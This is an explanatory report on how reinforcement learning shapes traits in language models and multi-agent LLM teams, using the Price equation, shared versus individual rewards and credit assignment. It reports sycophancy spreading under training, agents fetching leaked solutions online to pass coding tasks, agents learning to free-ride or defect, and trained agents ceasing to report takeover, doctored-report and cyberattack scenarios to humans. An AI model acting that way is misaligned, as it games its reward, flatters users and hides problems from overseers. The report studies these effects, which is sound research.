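Each step of reinforcement learning makes some of a language model's possible outputs more probable and others less, depending on the rewards they brought. The outputs are the population, and a gain in probability takes the place of offspring. A team of agents can therefore become more cooperative or more selfish without any agent reproducing, dying, or joining or leaving the team.

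### The Price equation for training

Let Pr(x, a) be the probability that the prompt is x and the model answers a. A score s(x, a) measures some trait of the answer, for example 1 if it follows a hint in the prompt and 0 if it does not. The level of the trait, T, is the average score:

T = Σ Pr(x, a) × s(x, a).

A training step changes each probability to Pr′(x, a). Soubki and colleagues define a weight, ω, as Pr′/Pr, so an answer with ω = 1.1 has become 10% more probable. This weight corresponds to an agent's relative fitness, and it also averages 1. If the step changes the scores too, by Δs, the earlier derivation carries over and gives the Price equation for training:

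change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs).

The last term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as whether an answer follows the hint, because the same text has the same trait whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can be nonzero for a trait measured inside the network, since training can change how the network represents the same text.

The equation holds for any update, including one that has nothing to do with reward. To bring in reward, suppose that a step multiplies each output's probability by 1 + ηA, where A is the output's average advantage and η is a small step size. With η = 0.1, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 becomes 5% more probable. For a trait of the text, the equation becomes

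change in T = η × Cov(A, s).

A trait therefore spreads if outputs with it earn more reward on average than outputs without it, whatever the reason. Biologists call this idealised update the replicator equation. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives a similar equation for agents with both a memory and a policy. Policies spread if their effective reward is above the current average, and otherwise decline. Each policy's reward emerges from what the agents do and learn, whereas in most evolutionary models the modeller sets it in advance.

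### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Soubki and colleagues call it "trait hitchhiking" when training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward does not target. They compare it to the breeding of silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

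In the simplest test, the policy was a table of probabilities for 16 possible actions on each of 512 prompts. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion weights, on arithmetic questions with four options each. The questions came with a hint, which was a user's guess at the answer. The guess was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no guess. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used eight answers to each of 16 new questions.

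Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy by asking the model 512 further questions twice each, with a different wrong guess from the user each time. They calculated how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested another one. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores the user and 1 for a model that always agrees. The model came to agree with almost all wrong guesses in the 50%, 75% and 90% conditions, but the guess had almost no effect in the 10%, 25% and no-guess conditions. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over all 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured change.

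Selection favours agreeing with the user only when agreement earns more reward than the model would get by answering on its own. Guessing at random among four options earns 0.25 on average. Agreeing with a user who is right half the time earns 0.5, so selection favours agreement for as long as the model is bad at arithmetic. If the user is right only a quarter of the time, agreeing earns no more than guessing.

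Another experiment followed traits inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features. They tracked five features that were most active when the model answered correctly, five most active when it answered wrongly, and five with no such link. The features linked to correct answers generally became more active and those linked to wrong answers less active, while the others stayed near their starting levels. The features' activity stopped changing after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. The equation's estimates of the change at each update correlated with the measured changes at 0.98.

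In a team, idle turns could hitchhike in the same way. If one member happens to idle more often in successful attempts, training makes idling more likely, even if the idling contributed nothing to the success.

### Where the analogy with evolution stops

An animal's fitness counts its own offspring, but an output's ω also depends on the rewards given to other outputs. One set of weights produces every output, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of answers the model has never produced. In the sycophancy experiment, training changed the model's answers to test questions on which it had never been rewarded. These questions were new to the model and presented the user's guess in different words from the training prompts.

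Common training methods also depart from the replicator equation. A language model's final step is a softmax, which turns a score for each option into a probability. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows that a basic policy-gradient update changes each action's score in proportion to its advantage times its current probability. Suppose actions A and B both earn 1 and have probabilities of 30% and 10%, while a third action earns nothing. A and B both have an advantage of 0.6, so under the replicator equation A would stay three times as probable as B. The policy gradient raises A's score three times as much as B's, so A becomes more than three times as probable.

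A behaviour can spread because it is already common, even when a rarer one earns more reward. Geodesic models a system that can complete 80% of its tasks honestly but could get full reward on all of them by cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the system first learns to do the work honestly and turns to cheating only with further training. Luck also matters when batches of attempts are small, because whichever successful behaviour the system happens to try early can become established.

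With only two actions, cooperate and defect, the replicator equation and the policy gradient move the share of cooperation, p, in the same direction but at different speeds. The replicator equation changes p in proportion to p(1 − p), and the policy gradient in proportion to the square of p(1 − p). If the advantage of one action over the other is held fixed, p changes about 25 times more slowly at 1% cooperation than at 50% under the replicator equation, and about 640 times more slowly under the policy gradient. Rare cooperation may therefore stay rare for a long time even when training favours it.

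Natural selection needs a population that varies, while a developer can train a single network. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows how one formula covers both cases. The formula multiplies a force, which pushes towards better performance, by a metric, which determines how far each parameter moves in response. It then adds terms for bias, such as momentum, and for noise. In a population, the metric consists of the variances and covariances of the traits, so a trait that does not vary cannot respond to selection. A single network has one value for each weight, and its metric comes from the training algorithm or the curvature of the problem.

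Soubki and colleagues say their equation accounts for change rather than forecasting it, because calculating ω requires the updated model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) goes further into causes with its Trait Selection Decomposition framework, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

### Splitting the change by team

The following split by team is original to this report. It applies Price's method for groups to the equation of Soubki and colleagues, who did not study teams, and assumes the small idealised updates described above.

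Suppose that the n members of a team all face the same situation and that each either cooperates or defects. A member's own reward follows the earlier fitness formula, with reward in place of copies:

reward = R₀ − c × (own cooperation) + b × (team's average cooperation).

Many teams attempt the same task, and training compares each reward with the average across all of them. The population consists of every action by every member. Its covariance is the covariance between team averages plus the average covariance inside teams, so

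change in cooperation = η × [Cov(team's average A, team's share of cooperation) + average Cov(A, s) within teams].

Under a shared reward, all members of a team have the same advantage, so the within-team term is zero. The between-team term is (b − c) × between-team variance, so cooperation rises whenever b is greater than c and the teams differ. Individual rewards restore the within-team term, −c × within-team variance, because a defector earns c more than a cooperating team-mate.

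A developer can also blend the two, giving each member (1 − L) times its own reward plus L times the team's average reward. The blend does not change a team's average, so the between-team term is the same for every L. But a defector now earns only (1 − L) × c more than a cooperating team-mate. Cooperation therefore rises when

(b − c) × between-team variance > (1 − L) × c × within-team variance.

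In teams of four with b = 2, c = 1 and R₀ = 0, where members cooperate half the time and choose independently, the total variance is 0.25. A quarter of it, 0.0625, lies between teams, and the other 0.1875 within them. The condition becomes 0.0625 > (1 − L) × 0.1875, so L must be greater than 2/3.

Calculating from the rewards gives the same result. A cooperator's three teammates each cooperate half the time, so on average 62.5% of its team cooperates, compared with 37.5% of a defector's team.

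| Average reward for | Own reward only (L = 0) | Blend with L = 2/3 | Team's average only (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Defecting | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

At L = 0.8, cooperating earns 0.1 more than defecting on average, so cooperation spreads. But defection is not fully suppressed, because a defector in any mixed team still earns 0.2 more than a cooperator in that team. This advantage disappears only at L = 1.

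Larger teams need a more fully shared reward. If members choose independently, the general threshold is L > 1 − (b − c)/(c × (n − 1)), however common cooperation currently is. With the same b and c, the threshold rises to about 0.86 for teams of eight and 0.95 for teams of 20.

The baseline matters as much as the blend of rewards. If the developer compared each member's own reward with its team's average instead of the average across all teams, every team's average advantage would be zero. As in soft selection, the between-team term would then disappear, and cooperation would decline however large b was.

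### Why identical weights are not enough

Training can make agents with identical weights defect against one another, whereas genetically identical cells have no evolutionary conflict. If the four team members in the example are copies of one model that cooperates half the time, each copy still samples its action independently, so every team is a random group with r = 1/n = 1/4. With individual rewards, r × b is only 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1, so training makes the model defect more.

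For example, suppose one copy defects while the other three cooperate. The defector earns 1.5 and each cooperator earns 0.5. Because all four share the same weights, training then makes every copy more likely to defect. If training continues, they all end up defecting and earning nothing, although each would earn 1 if they all cooperated.

Selection here acts on actions, which can differ between copies of a model even though their weights are identical. If the copies used the same random draws in the same situation, they would always act alike, and r, the correlation between two members' actions, would be 1. In the example, individual rewards favour cooperation if r is above 1/3.

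A correlation between team-mates does not count towards r if it comes only from differences between prompts. For example, if only some teams have a prompt that encourages cooperation, members will resemble their team-mates. This resemblance does not add to r because training raises the probability of an action only by lowering the probability of other actions in response to the same prompt.

Parameter sharing means using one set of weights for several agents. It makes little difference to this problem, as results for agents with separate weights show. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a population of agents that play a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. An agent that cooperates loses c, and its partner gains b. Each agent's probability of cooperating stays fixed during a series of rounds, after which the agent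 adjusts it according to its own rewards.

On average, these agents provably all end up defecting, whether they switch partners after every round or keep the same partner throughout. Keeping a partner does not help because neither agent remembers what the other did, so cooperating now brings no reward later.

Cooperation can grow if agents stay together only after both have cooperated. Under this rule, cooperating has an average advantage of b × V − 2c over two rounds, where V is the variance of the cooperation rate across the population. An agent loses c in each round it cooperates, but cooperating in the first round may let it keep a partner who is probably more cooperative than average. The result is the same if pairs stay together only after both have defected, because that rule leaves defectors with worse partners.

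V cannot exceed 1/4, so b must be more than eight times c for cooperation to grow when a series lasts two rounds. Russell and colleagues give a looser bound of four times, but their formula implies eight. Longer series lower this threshold. Even then, the population does not reach full cooperation. As agents become more alike, V falls until the benefit of keeping a good partner no longer exceeds the cost.

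If all the agents are copies of one model, V is zero from the start. An agent that leaves its partner then only gets another copy with the same cooperation rate, and the advantage of cooperating is −2c. By this formula, identical weights make cooperation harder to establish, because they remove the differences that partner selection relies on.

The learning rule can also affect cooperation. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 independent learners that met in random pairs. Some used ordinary policy gradients and others used LOLA, in which a learner accounts for how its partner is learning. LOLA promoted cooperation in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating brings the highest reward if the partner cooperates too. It delayed cooperation in the Hawk-Dove game, where two players compete for a resource and both lose if they fight.

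### Varying the weights instead of the actions

A developer can also compare whole sets of weights. An evolution strategy, for example, makes many slightly altered versions of a model's weights, scores each one, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored best. If every member of a team runs the same version, all the variation in weights lies between teams, and r is 1. A more cooperative version raises its own team's rewards, and the team contains no other version that could exploit it. Cooperation therefore increases whenever b is greater than c, even if members are rewarded individually.

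Whether training favours defection therefore depends on how the developer fills the teams. Putting four randomly chosen versions in each team would reduce r to 1/4, and the same individual rewards would then favour versions that defect more.

This account fits the success of identical robots in the experiment by Waibel, Keller and Floreano. But r = 1 helps only if agents are scored while working together. Takata and colleagues scored each network alone.

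Population-based training combines both kinds of variation. It trains several models side by side, usually by reinforcement learning, and periodically replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as nested in this way, with a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, limiting the damage from a fast inner one that may be optimizing for the wrong goal. The essay compares the outer levels to the groups in group selection.

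The two processes can also change cooperation in opposite directions. Suppose each model fills its own teams of four and is trained on individual rewards, with b = 2 and c = 1 as before. If η is 0.01 and the models cooperate about half the time, each update lowers cooperation by about 0.125 percentage points, so 40 updates lower it by about 5 points. The developer then keeps the half of the models with the highest team scores, which are also the most cooperative. If the models' cooperation rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, this raises average cooperation by only about 4 points. Cooperation would therefore decline overall unless the developer selected more often or kept a smaller share of the models. As in Maynard Smith's haystack model, defection spreads further when more time passes between rounds of group selection.

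Population-based training makes this worse because it copies a model's trained weights, so any defection the model has learned passes to its copies. Animals, by contrast, pass on the genes they started with but not what they learn during their lives, as Frank notes.

### Idleness under a shared reward

A shared reward removes the advantage of defection but does not prevent free-riding. An idle member receives the same reward as its team-mates, and if that reward depends only on the team's result, saving effort earns it nothing extra. Training therefore discourages idleness only to the extent that it worsens the team's result.

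That loss becomes harder to detect as the team grows. In the example, one member's choice to cooperate or defect changes the team's average reward by (b − c)/n, which is 0.25 in a team of four and 0.01 in a team of 100. The other members' choices also change the reward from one attempt to the next, typically by about 0.22 in the team of four and 0.05 in the team of 100, where this variation is five times the effect of the member's own choice. If each member has separate weights and learns only from its own actions, the larger team needs about 33 times as many attempts to measure one member's effect equally well.

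Shared weights reduce the problem when all members face the same situation. Their choices are then samples from one policy, so the number of members that contribute provides a training signal, regardless of which ones do. The problem returns if only one role tends to idle, because only that role's turns provide evidence about it.

Many tasks have only two outcomes, success and failure, which adds more noise. Suppose a team succeeds 80% of the time when everyone works. If one member's idleness lowered this to 64%, the expected difference would be twice its standard error after about 60 attempts with the member working and 60 with it idle. If the team were larger and idleness lowered the success rate only to 76%, this would take about 860 attempts of each kind.

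If an agent's teammates would succeed without its help, it earns the same reward for idling as for working, and training may strengthen whichever behaviour was more common at the start. In Geodesic's model, this happens when both behaviours do better than some third one, such as interrupting the teammates with wrong answers.

Individual rewards do not necessarily solve this problem, because they can discourage work that lowers a member's reward by more than its share of the benefit raises it. Rewarding each member for its estimated contribution to the team's result would strengthen the training signal without rewarding harm to the team, as long as the estimates are accurate.

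### Five ways to train a team

The table applies the same formula to five arrangements, assuming that members choose their actions independently and that training reinforces actions. Here, contributing counts as cooperation, and a member that does not contribute is idle.

| Weights and reward | Membership | Cooperation rises when | Does a defector earn more than its team-mates? | What happens to an idle member |
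|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, individual rewards | Any | b > n × c | Yes | Training favours its idleness if b < n × c, and spreads it to every copy |
| Shared weights, shared reward | Any | b > c | No | Training discourages idleness, but only weakly if one role idles |
| Separate weights, individual rewards | Fixed | b > n × c | Yes | Training favours idleness if b < n × c, but only in that member's weights |
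| Separate weights, shared reward | Fixed | b > c | No | Training discourages idleness, but weakly in a large team |
| Separate weights, shared reward | Swapped between teams | b > c | No | The signal is as weak as in a fixed team, but its average score over many teams reveals it |

Sharing the reward among agents changes the threshold for cooperation. Sharing weights determines how widely a behaviour spreads once training has reinforced it, but does not change the threshold.

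Swapping members between teams helps a developer choose which agents to copy. In a fixed team with a shared reward, every member has the same score, so the developer can't tell from the scores who is idle. If an agent works in random teams of four, the noise in its average score falls from about 0.22 after one team to 0.03 after 50, far below the 0.25 difference between an agent that always contributes and one that never does. With individual rewards, swapping would not help in this way, because agents that exploit each new set of team-mates would have the highest averages.

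But swapping can also break up members who work well together. A shared reward makes all selection depend on the team's success, which is one requirement for an adapted unit, but it does not guarantee that training finds the best combination of members. In the earlier example of planners and checkers, a pair of generalists earns 1, a planner with a checker earns 3, and any other pair that includes a specialist earns 0.5. Suppose one agent occasionally tries planning and its partner occasionally tries checking. Planning earns more than generalist work only if the partner already checks more than one time in six. Below that rate, training discourages planning even though both agents share the reward, and it likewise discourages checking if the partner plans less than one time in six.

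A developer could get past this obstacle by giving the two agents different role prompts from the start, so that one tries planning while the other tries checking. If the developer then swapped members at random, regardless of role, half of a large pool's pairs would contain two planners or two checkers, and each of those pairs would earn 0.5 instead of 3.

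## Language-model teams trained on one shared reward

If every member of a team receives the same reward, a member that defects earns no more than its team-mates. Zarov and colleagues trained the organisations in Avalon-M1 this way for 200 steps on 147 kinds of task, including rebuilding software libraries, proving theorems and betting on sports. At ten points during training, they tested how the model treated other agents and whether it reported problems to humans.

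### Training the organisations

Each attempt at a task follows the same steps:

1. The training program sets a limit of zero to eight on how many specialists the chief executive may employ at once. In about a fifth of attempts the limit is zero, and the chief executive works alone.
2. The chief executive hires specialists, and the organisation loses some reward for every place it leaves unfilled.
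3. The agents work at the same time and coordinate through a message board. A message never interrupts its recipient, which sees it at its next turn.
4. Work stops when the task ends, when the chief executive gives a final answer, or when time runs out. The time limit rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end.
5. The program gives every token (a word or piece of a word) that any member wrote the same advantage, based on the organisation's total reward.

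A shared reward does not by itself favour working in parallel, because without a time limit a single agent could earn the same reward by taking longer. Many of the tasks give reward as the work proceeds, for example for each software test passed, so an organisation that gets more done before the deadline earns more.

Apart from small penalties for faulty tool calls, the reward does not depend on which agent did what. When the work ends, the chief executive dismisses the specialists and scores each from 0 to 10, but these scores do not affect the reward. A habit therefore spreads only if organisations with more of it get higher rewards, whichever member has it.

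### Scores and speed

Avalon-M1's average score across 16 benchmarks and four organisation sizes rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after it. The trained model did better with up to eight specialists than as a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score was 3.6 points higher. The benefit varied widely by task.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as 8 specialists | Eight separate agents, one answer chosen | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
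|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Online research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |

Much of the organisation's gain over the single agent came from writing more tokens. On the benchmarks where the organisation did better, a single agent made to write as many tokens achieved about four fifths of the same improvement. When eight agents worked separately and the model then chose one of their answers, the score was within a point of the organisation's on average.

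The organisation's clearer advantage was speed, which the deadline had rewarded. It took about a third as long as the lone agent with extra tokens and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents.

Having specialists does not always help a model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, built on the same base model, did worse as an organisation than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Zarov and colleagues caution that the model may have had trouble with the unfamiliar tools rather than with teamwork.

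### Leads and reviewers

Early in training, all the specialists typically reported directly to the chief executive. Later, chief executives increasingly hired a lead engineer. Across 15 kinds of software-building task, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Specialists read the lead's working record 15 times as often as another colleague's. The lead was also the main builder, making twice as many tool calls that produced work as the other specialists did. It spent 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the others.

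The opening plans for these tasks changed in the same direction. The share of plans that assigned components of the program to different agents fell from 71% to 36%, while the share that had one agent build and others test and review rose from 22% to 49%.

Across all tasks, the share of organisations in which a member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In one betting task, an analyst found that a colleague's prediction model lost money on fights outside its training data, and the chief executive stopped the betting. Specialists also planned or offered to help a team-mate more often, in 10% of attempts early in training and almost 60% near the end.

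A reviewer adds nothing to the product directly, so rewarding agents for their own output would discourage reviewing. A shared reward favours reviewing whenever it improves the result more than spending the same time on production would. The rise in reviewing fits this reasoning, but Zarov and colleagues did not train any organisations on individual rewards, so their results don't show that the shared reward caused it.

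Some specialists may still have been free-riding. By the fitted growth rates, eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much code as one. The ratio was about 3.9 on open-ended tasks and only 1.9 on tasks with a fixed specification. Extra agents have less to write when the specification is fixed, and some specialists were testing or reviewing instead, but idleness would also lower these figures. Zarov and colleagues report no measure of each agent's influence like the one that revealed the idle agent in ReMA.

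### Cooperation in games outside training

Zarov and colleagues tested whether cooperation carried over to new situations by having copies of the model play games they had not trained it on.

| Game | Result at different training steps |
|---|---|
| Public goods, with punishment | Agents contributed 94–97% of their endowment throughout |
| Public goods, without punishment | They contributed 49% at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200 |
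| Stag hunt | The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% |
| Shared fishery | Agents asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable quota throughout |
| Two rival teams | Agents spent 56% of their budget against the other team at step 50, about 2% at steps 150–165 and 10–12% at steps 180–200 |
| Self-sacrifice | Enough agents gave up their lives in all 270 runs up to step 190, but in only 28 of 30 at step 200 |

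In the stag hunt, six of the eight agents had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while an agent that hunted hare was sure of a smaller payoff. As training went on, the agents referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff and to the risk that too few others would join, but they did not describe their choices in more selfish terms. Successful hunts per run fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

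When agents spent less against the rival team, they kept more for themselves or spent more on their own team. A fund that benefited both teams never received more than 1% of the total.

In the self-sacrifice game, a crew of eight was running out of air. Two had to leave, and almost certainly die, so that the others could last until rescue. Early versions of the model often sacrificed more agents than necessary. The average excess was 0.73 agents per run at step 50 and 0.20 at step 200. Crews could draw lots, but the result was not binding. In the two runs that failed, most of the agents drawn refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

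Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation held up when it was enforced or brought rewards within the episode, and declined when it relied on trust. The effect of punishment supports the first part, and the stag hunt supports the second. The public goods game without punishment is weaker evidence of a decline, because contributions were about the same at step 200 as at step 50. They rose and collapsed in between, so comparing only steps 100 and 150 would exaggerate the trend.

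### Whether the organisation is one organism

An organismic unit needs members whose behaviour is adapted to the group's success, with little or no selection among them. Avalon-M1's design comes close to meeting the requirement on selection during training. All members run on the same weights and receive the same advantage, so training cannot favour one member over another in the same organisation.

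The organisations only partly met the first requirement. Leads, reviews and offers of help became more common under a reward for the whole organisation. But the organisations were still far from optimal, since eight specialists did worse than four on mathematical proofs and worse than a single agent on command-line tasks.

Training also adapts an organisation to the score it is trained on, which may differ from what the developer wants. After Zarov and colleagues removed the solutions to some programming tasks from the files' history, 24 of 66 attempts in one audit fetched the original code or a fix for it from the internet instead. These attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

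In the public goods game, an agent kept whatever it did not contribute, whereas in training everything it earned went into the common total, so the games do not show that members of a working organisation defect. The lower contributions at step 150 show that cooperation learned under a shared reward did not reliably carry over to separate payoffs. Copies of the model may therefore act as one unit when they share a reward but not when their payoffs are separate. This fits the argument in *Contextual organismality* that a group's unity depends on its conditions.

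An organisation also leaves no offspring. Its roster, files and messages do not last beyond the attempt, and the next chief executive plans a new organisation from scratch. Only the weights carry over, along with any tendency they encode to hire leads or reviewers.

### Refusing harmful acts and reporting them

In three further scenarios, agents could do something harmful or report it. The harmful acts were taking control from a human committee, signing a doctored safety report, and joining other agents in a cyberattack. At every stage of training, no agent took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineer agents refused to sign the report.

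Reporting to humans fell in all three scenarios, and in two of them it stayed low. In the takeover scenario, agents raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run at step 50, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 onwards. In the cyberattack scenario, 77% of runs included a report at step 50, but at most 3% did from step 150 onwards. In the doctored-report scenario, 68% of engineers told the regulator at step 50, fewer than 40% around step 170, and 53% at step 200.

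Agents that did not report the problem had usually recognised it. In the takeover scenario, for example, most considered using their power to override the committee and decided against it. Zarov and colleagues call this pattern "organisational insularity". They suggest that training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation, and so biased them towards handling problems internally.

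The experiments cannot confirm this explanation. Training never rewarded outside reporting, yet reporting of the doctored document recovered after step 170, so the missing reward cannot fully explain the changes in reporting. Zarov and colleagues also cite research in which single agents blew the whistle less often when their tasks were more complex or offered other courses of action. Long, complicated training tasks might therefore have reduced reporting even without teams or a shared reward. From step 186 onward, the agents applying the pressure in the cyberattack scenario also ran on a different version of the model, although reporting had collapsed well before then.

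Zarov and colleagues plan to reward external reporting in future training. If reporting recovered in all three scenarios, that would support their explanation, but it would not show that the shared reward caused the decline.

### Shared and individual rewards on the same task

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, compared shared and individual rewards, a comparison that is missing for Avalon-M1. They trained teams of four copies of one small model, with no leader or assigned roles. Each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in ascending order. Some teams shared the reward for success. In others, an agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct.

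After training, the teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time and those with individual rewards 13%. A third version of the model, trained to imitate successful teams, succeeded 35% of the time. Under individual rewards, more and more agents read their team-mates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. All four agents had the same weights, so identical agents learned to defect against one another.

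The Price equation shows why. Suppose each agent sends its number half the time and nobody makes mistakes. If three agents send and one stays silent, only the silent agent has all four numbers, so it alone earns a reward. Selection within teams therefore favours silence. Selection between teams favours sending, because when all four send, all four can succeed. The two effects are exactly equal:

| Reward | Between teams | Within teams | Total |
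|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | +0.047 | −0.047 | 0 |
| Shared | +0.094 | 0 | +0.094 |

The figures are covariances between sending and reward, before any penalty for sending. Jha and colleagues also reduced the reward for success by up to a quarter as agents used more tokens. Under individual rewards, even a slight penalty for sending a message makes silence the better choice. Under a shared reward, a team succeeds half the time if a given member sends its number and one time in eight if it does not, so a small penalty makes little difference.

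The teams with a shared reward also became better organised. Early in training, about half of them included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, every member sent its number to the whole team exactly once. When compared on the same problems and with the same version of the model, teams that already did this early in training succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that used private messages.

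In a second task, agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit, which any of them could find alone. Individual and shared rewards worked about equally well. Jha and colleagues explain that reports from team-mates help each agent earn its own reward. That gives agents a reason to read messages, but not to keep sending them. The agents may have kept sending them because their teams had first learned from examples that included messages, whereas the teams in the number task had not.

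Both tasks were simple, the models were small, and each condition had only one training run. The gap between 93% and 13% is large, but repeated runs could change its size.

### When one agent does most of the work

A team can share a reward and still leave nearly all the work to one member, as happened in ReMA, where the planner's partner sat idle. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system where one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and creates workers to carry out the parts. The orchestrator may stop delegating and do everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls "serial collapse".

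This can happen even if delegating would eventually work better. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide tasks well may get less reward by delegating than by working alone. Training then makes it delegate less often, so it has fewer chances to learn how. The earlier pair of generalists faced the same obstacle, because planning increased the reward only if the partner was already checking often enough.

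The Kimi Team added a bonus for creating workers. By itself, that bonus would reward an orchestrator for creating many workers without dividing the task usefully, so a second bonus depends on how many subtasks the workers finish. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the reward for the result.

A limit on time also encourages useful delegation. When workers run in parallel, the Kimi Team counts only the slowest worker's steps. If three workers take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the count is 30. Splitting the longest job could reduce the count, but adding a worker to a short job would not.

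Avalon-M1's penalty for unfilled places serves a similar purpose, but it ensures only that the specialists exist, not that they do useful work. Concentrating the work in a few agents is not always a failure. Avalon-M1's lead engineers did much of the building while others tested and reviewed their work, and on command-line tasks a single agent did better than an organisation of any size.

The Kimi Team trains only the orchestrator, which is the larger difference between the two systems. The workers run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their output as part of the orchestrator's environment. The Kimi Team's reasons are that training all the agents together is unstable and that the final result is a poor measure of each worker's performance. Some workers may do badly even when the final answer is correct, or do well when it is wrong.

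Frozen workers can learn neither to free-ride nor to cooperate better. If they do too little work from the start, the orchestrator can only learn to instruct them differently or avoid using them. Because only the orchestrator learns, the system resembles Twyman and Gardner's colony under queen control, in which only the queen's genes shape the workers' behavior. On broad search tasks, the system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. No one has compared frozen and trained workers on Avalon-M1's tasks.

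### Scoring each agent's contribution

Other researchers keep every agent in training but try to reward each for its own contribution, so that an idle member no longer benefits from its teammates' work. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* classified the rewards used in 84 works up to May 2026. Of these, 10 used only a shared reward, 4 used only an individual one, and 15 used a mixture. Most of the others did not specify a reward for training agents, or rewarded something else, such as how well an orchestrator divided the work.

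#### Removing an agent

The simplest estimate of an agent's contribution compares the team's result with the result without that agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tried this with pairs in which a "thinker" writes out reasoning and a "solver" gives the answer. The solver also answers each question alone. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the solver's score alone. The thinker gets 1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. An idle thinker therefore earns nothing from questions that the solver would have answered correctly alone.

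Under one training method, this credit raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1.0 to 2.2 points over a shared reward for all four models tested. Results elsewhere were mixed. On another set of mathematics problems, one model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 52.5%, while another's fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. The credit method also used extra computing time to run the solver alone, so the gains do not show that it is more efficient.

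Subtracting the score the team would get without an agent from the team's actual score gives that agent's credit. This does not bring back competition within the team as long as the subtracted score does not depend on what the agent did, because the agent can then raise its credit only by raising the team's score. Li and colleagues prove that under this condition, the subtraction leaves the average direction of training unchanged. It can also make training less noisy, but only if the subtracted score is a good enough baseline.

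The condition could fail if an agent were removed partway through a task. If a specialist had kept an important file to itself, the others would do badly once the specialist was removed, and the specialist would get more credit because it had made itself hard to replace.

#### Shapley values

An agent's contribution can also depend on who else is in the team. If either of two agents could solve a problem alone, removing one makes no difference, so neither gets any credit. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this. It is the average amount an agent adds when it joins the team, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. The agents' values add up to the team's total.

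*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to train teams of language models, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) builds them into the rewards. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) explains that, with two agents, an agent's Shapley value is the average of what it achieves alone and what it adds to what its partner achieves alone.

Unlike credit based on removing an agent, Shapley values can reward an agent for harming its team. In a hypothetical example, a planner starts writing whole solutions instead of short plans. It gets better at solving problems alone, but its long messages distract the solver.

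| | Short plans | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone succeeds | 20% | 40% |
| Solver alone succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Both together succeed | 80% | 70% |
| Planner's credit by removal | 30 | 20 |
| Planner's Shapley value | 25 | 30 |
| Solver's Shapley value | 55 | 40 |

The change lowers the team's score by 10 points. Credit by removal discourages it, because the planner's credit falls by the same 10 points. But the planner's Shapley value rises by 5, because half of it depends on what the planner can do alone. Under Shapley credit, the planner therefore gains by making the team do worse, which is defection.

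Calculating Shapley values exactly is also slow, because it requires testing every possible team. An Avalon-M1 organisation with a chief executive and eight specialists has 511 possible teams, including the full one, and a single attempt can take hours. Removing each agent in turn would need only nine extra attempts.

#### Ratings from team-mates

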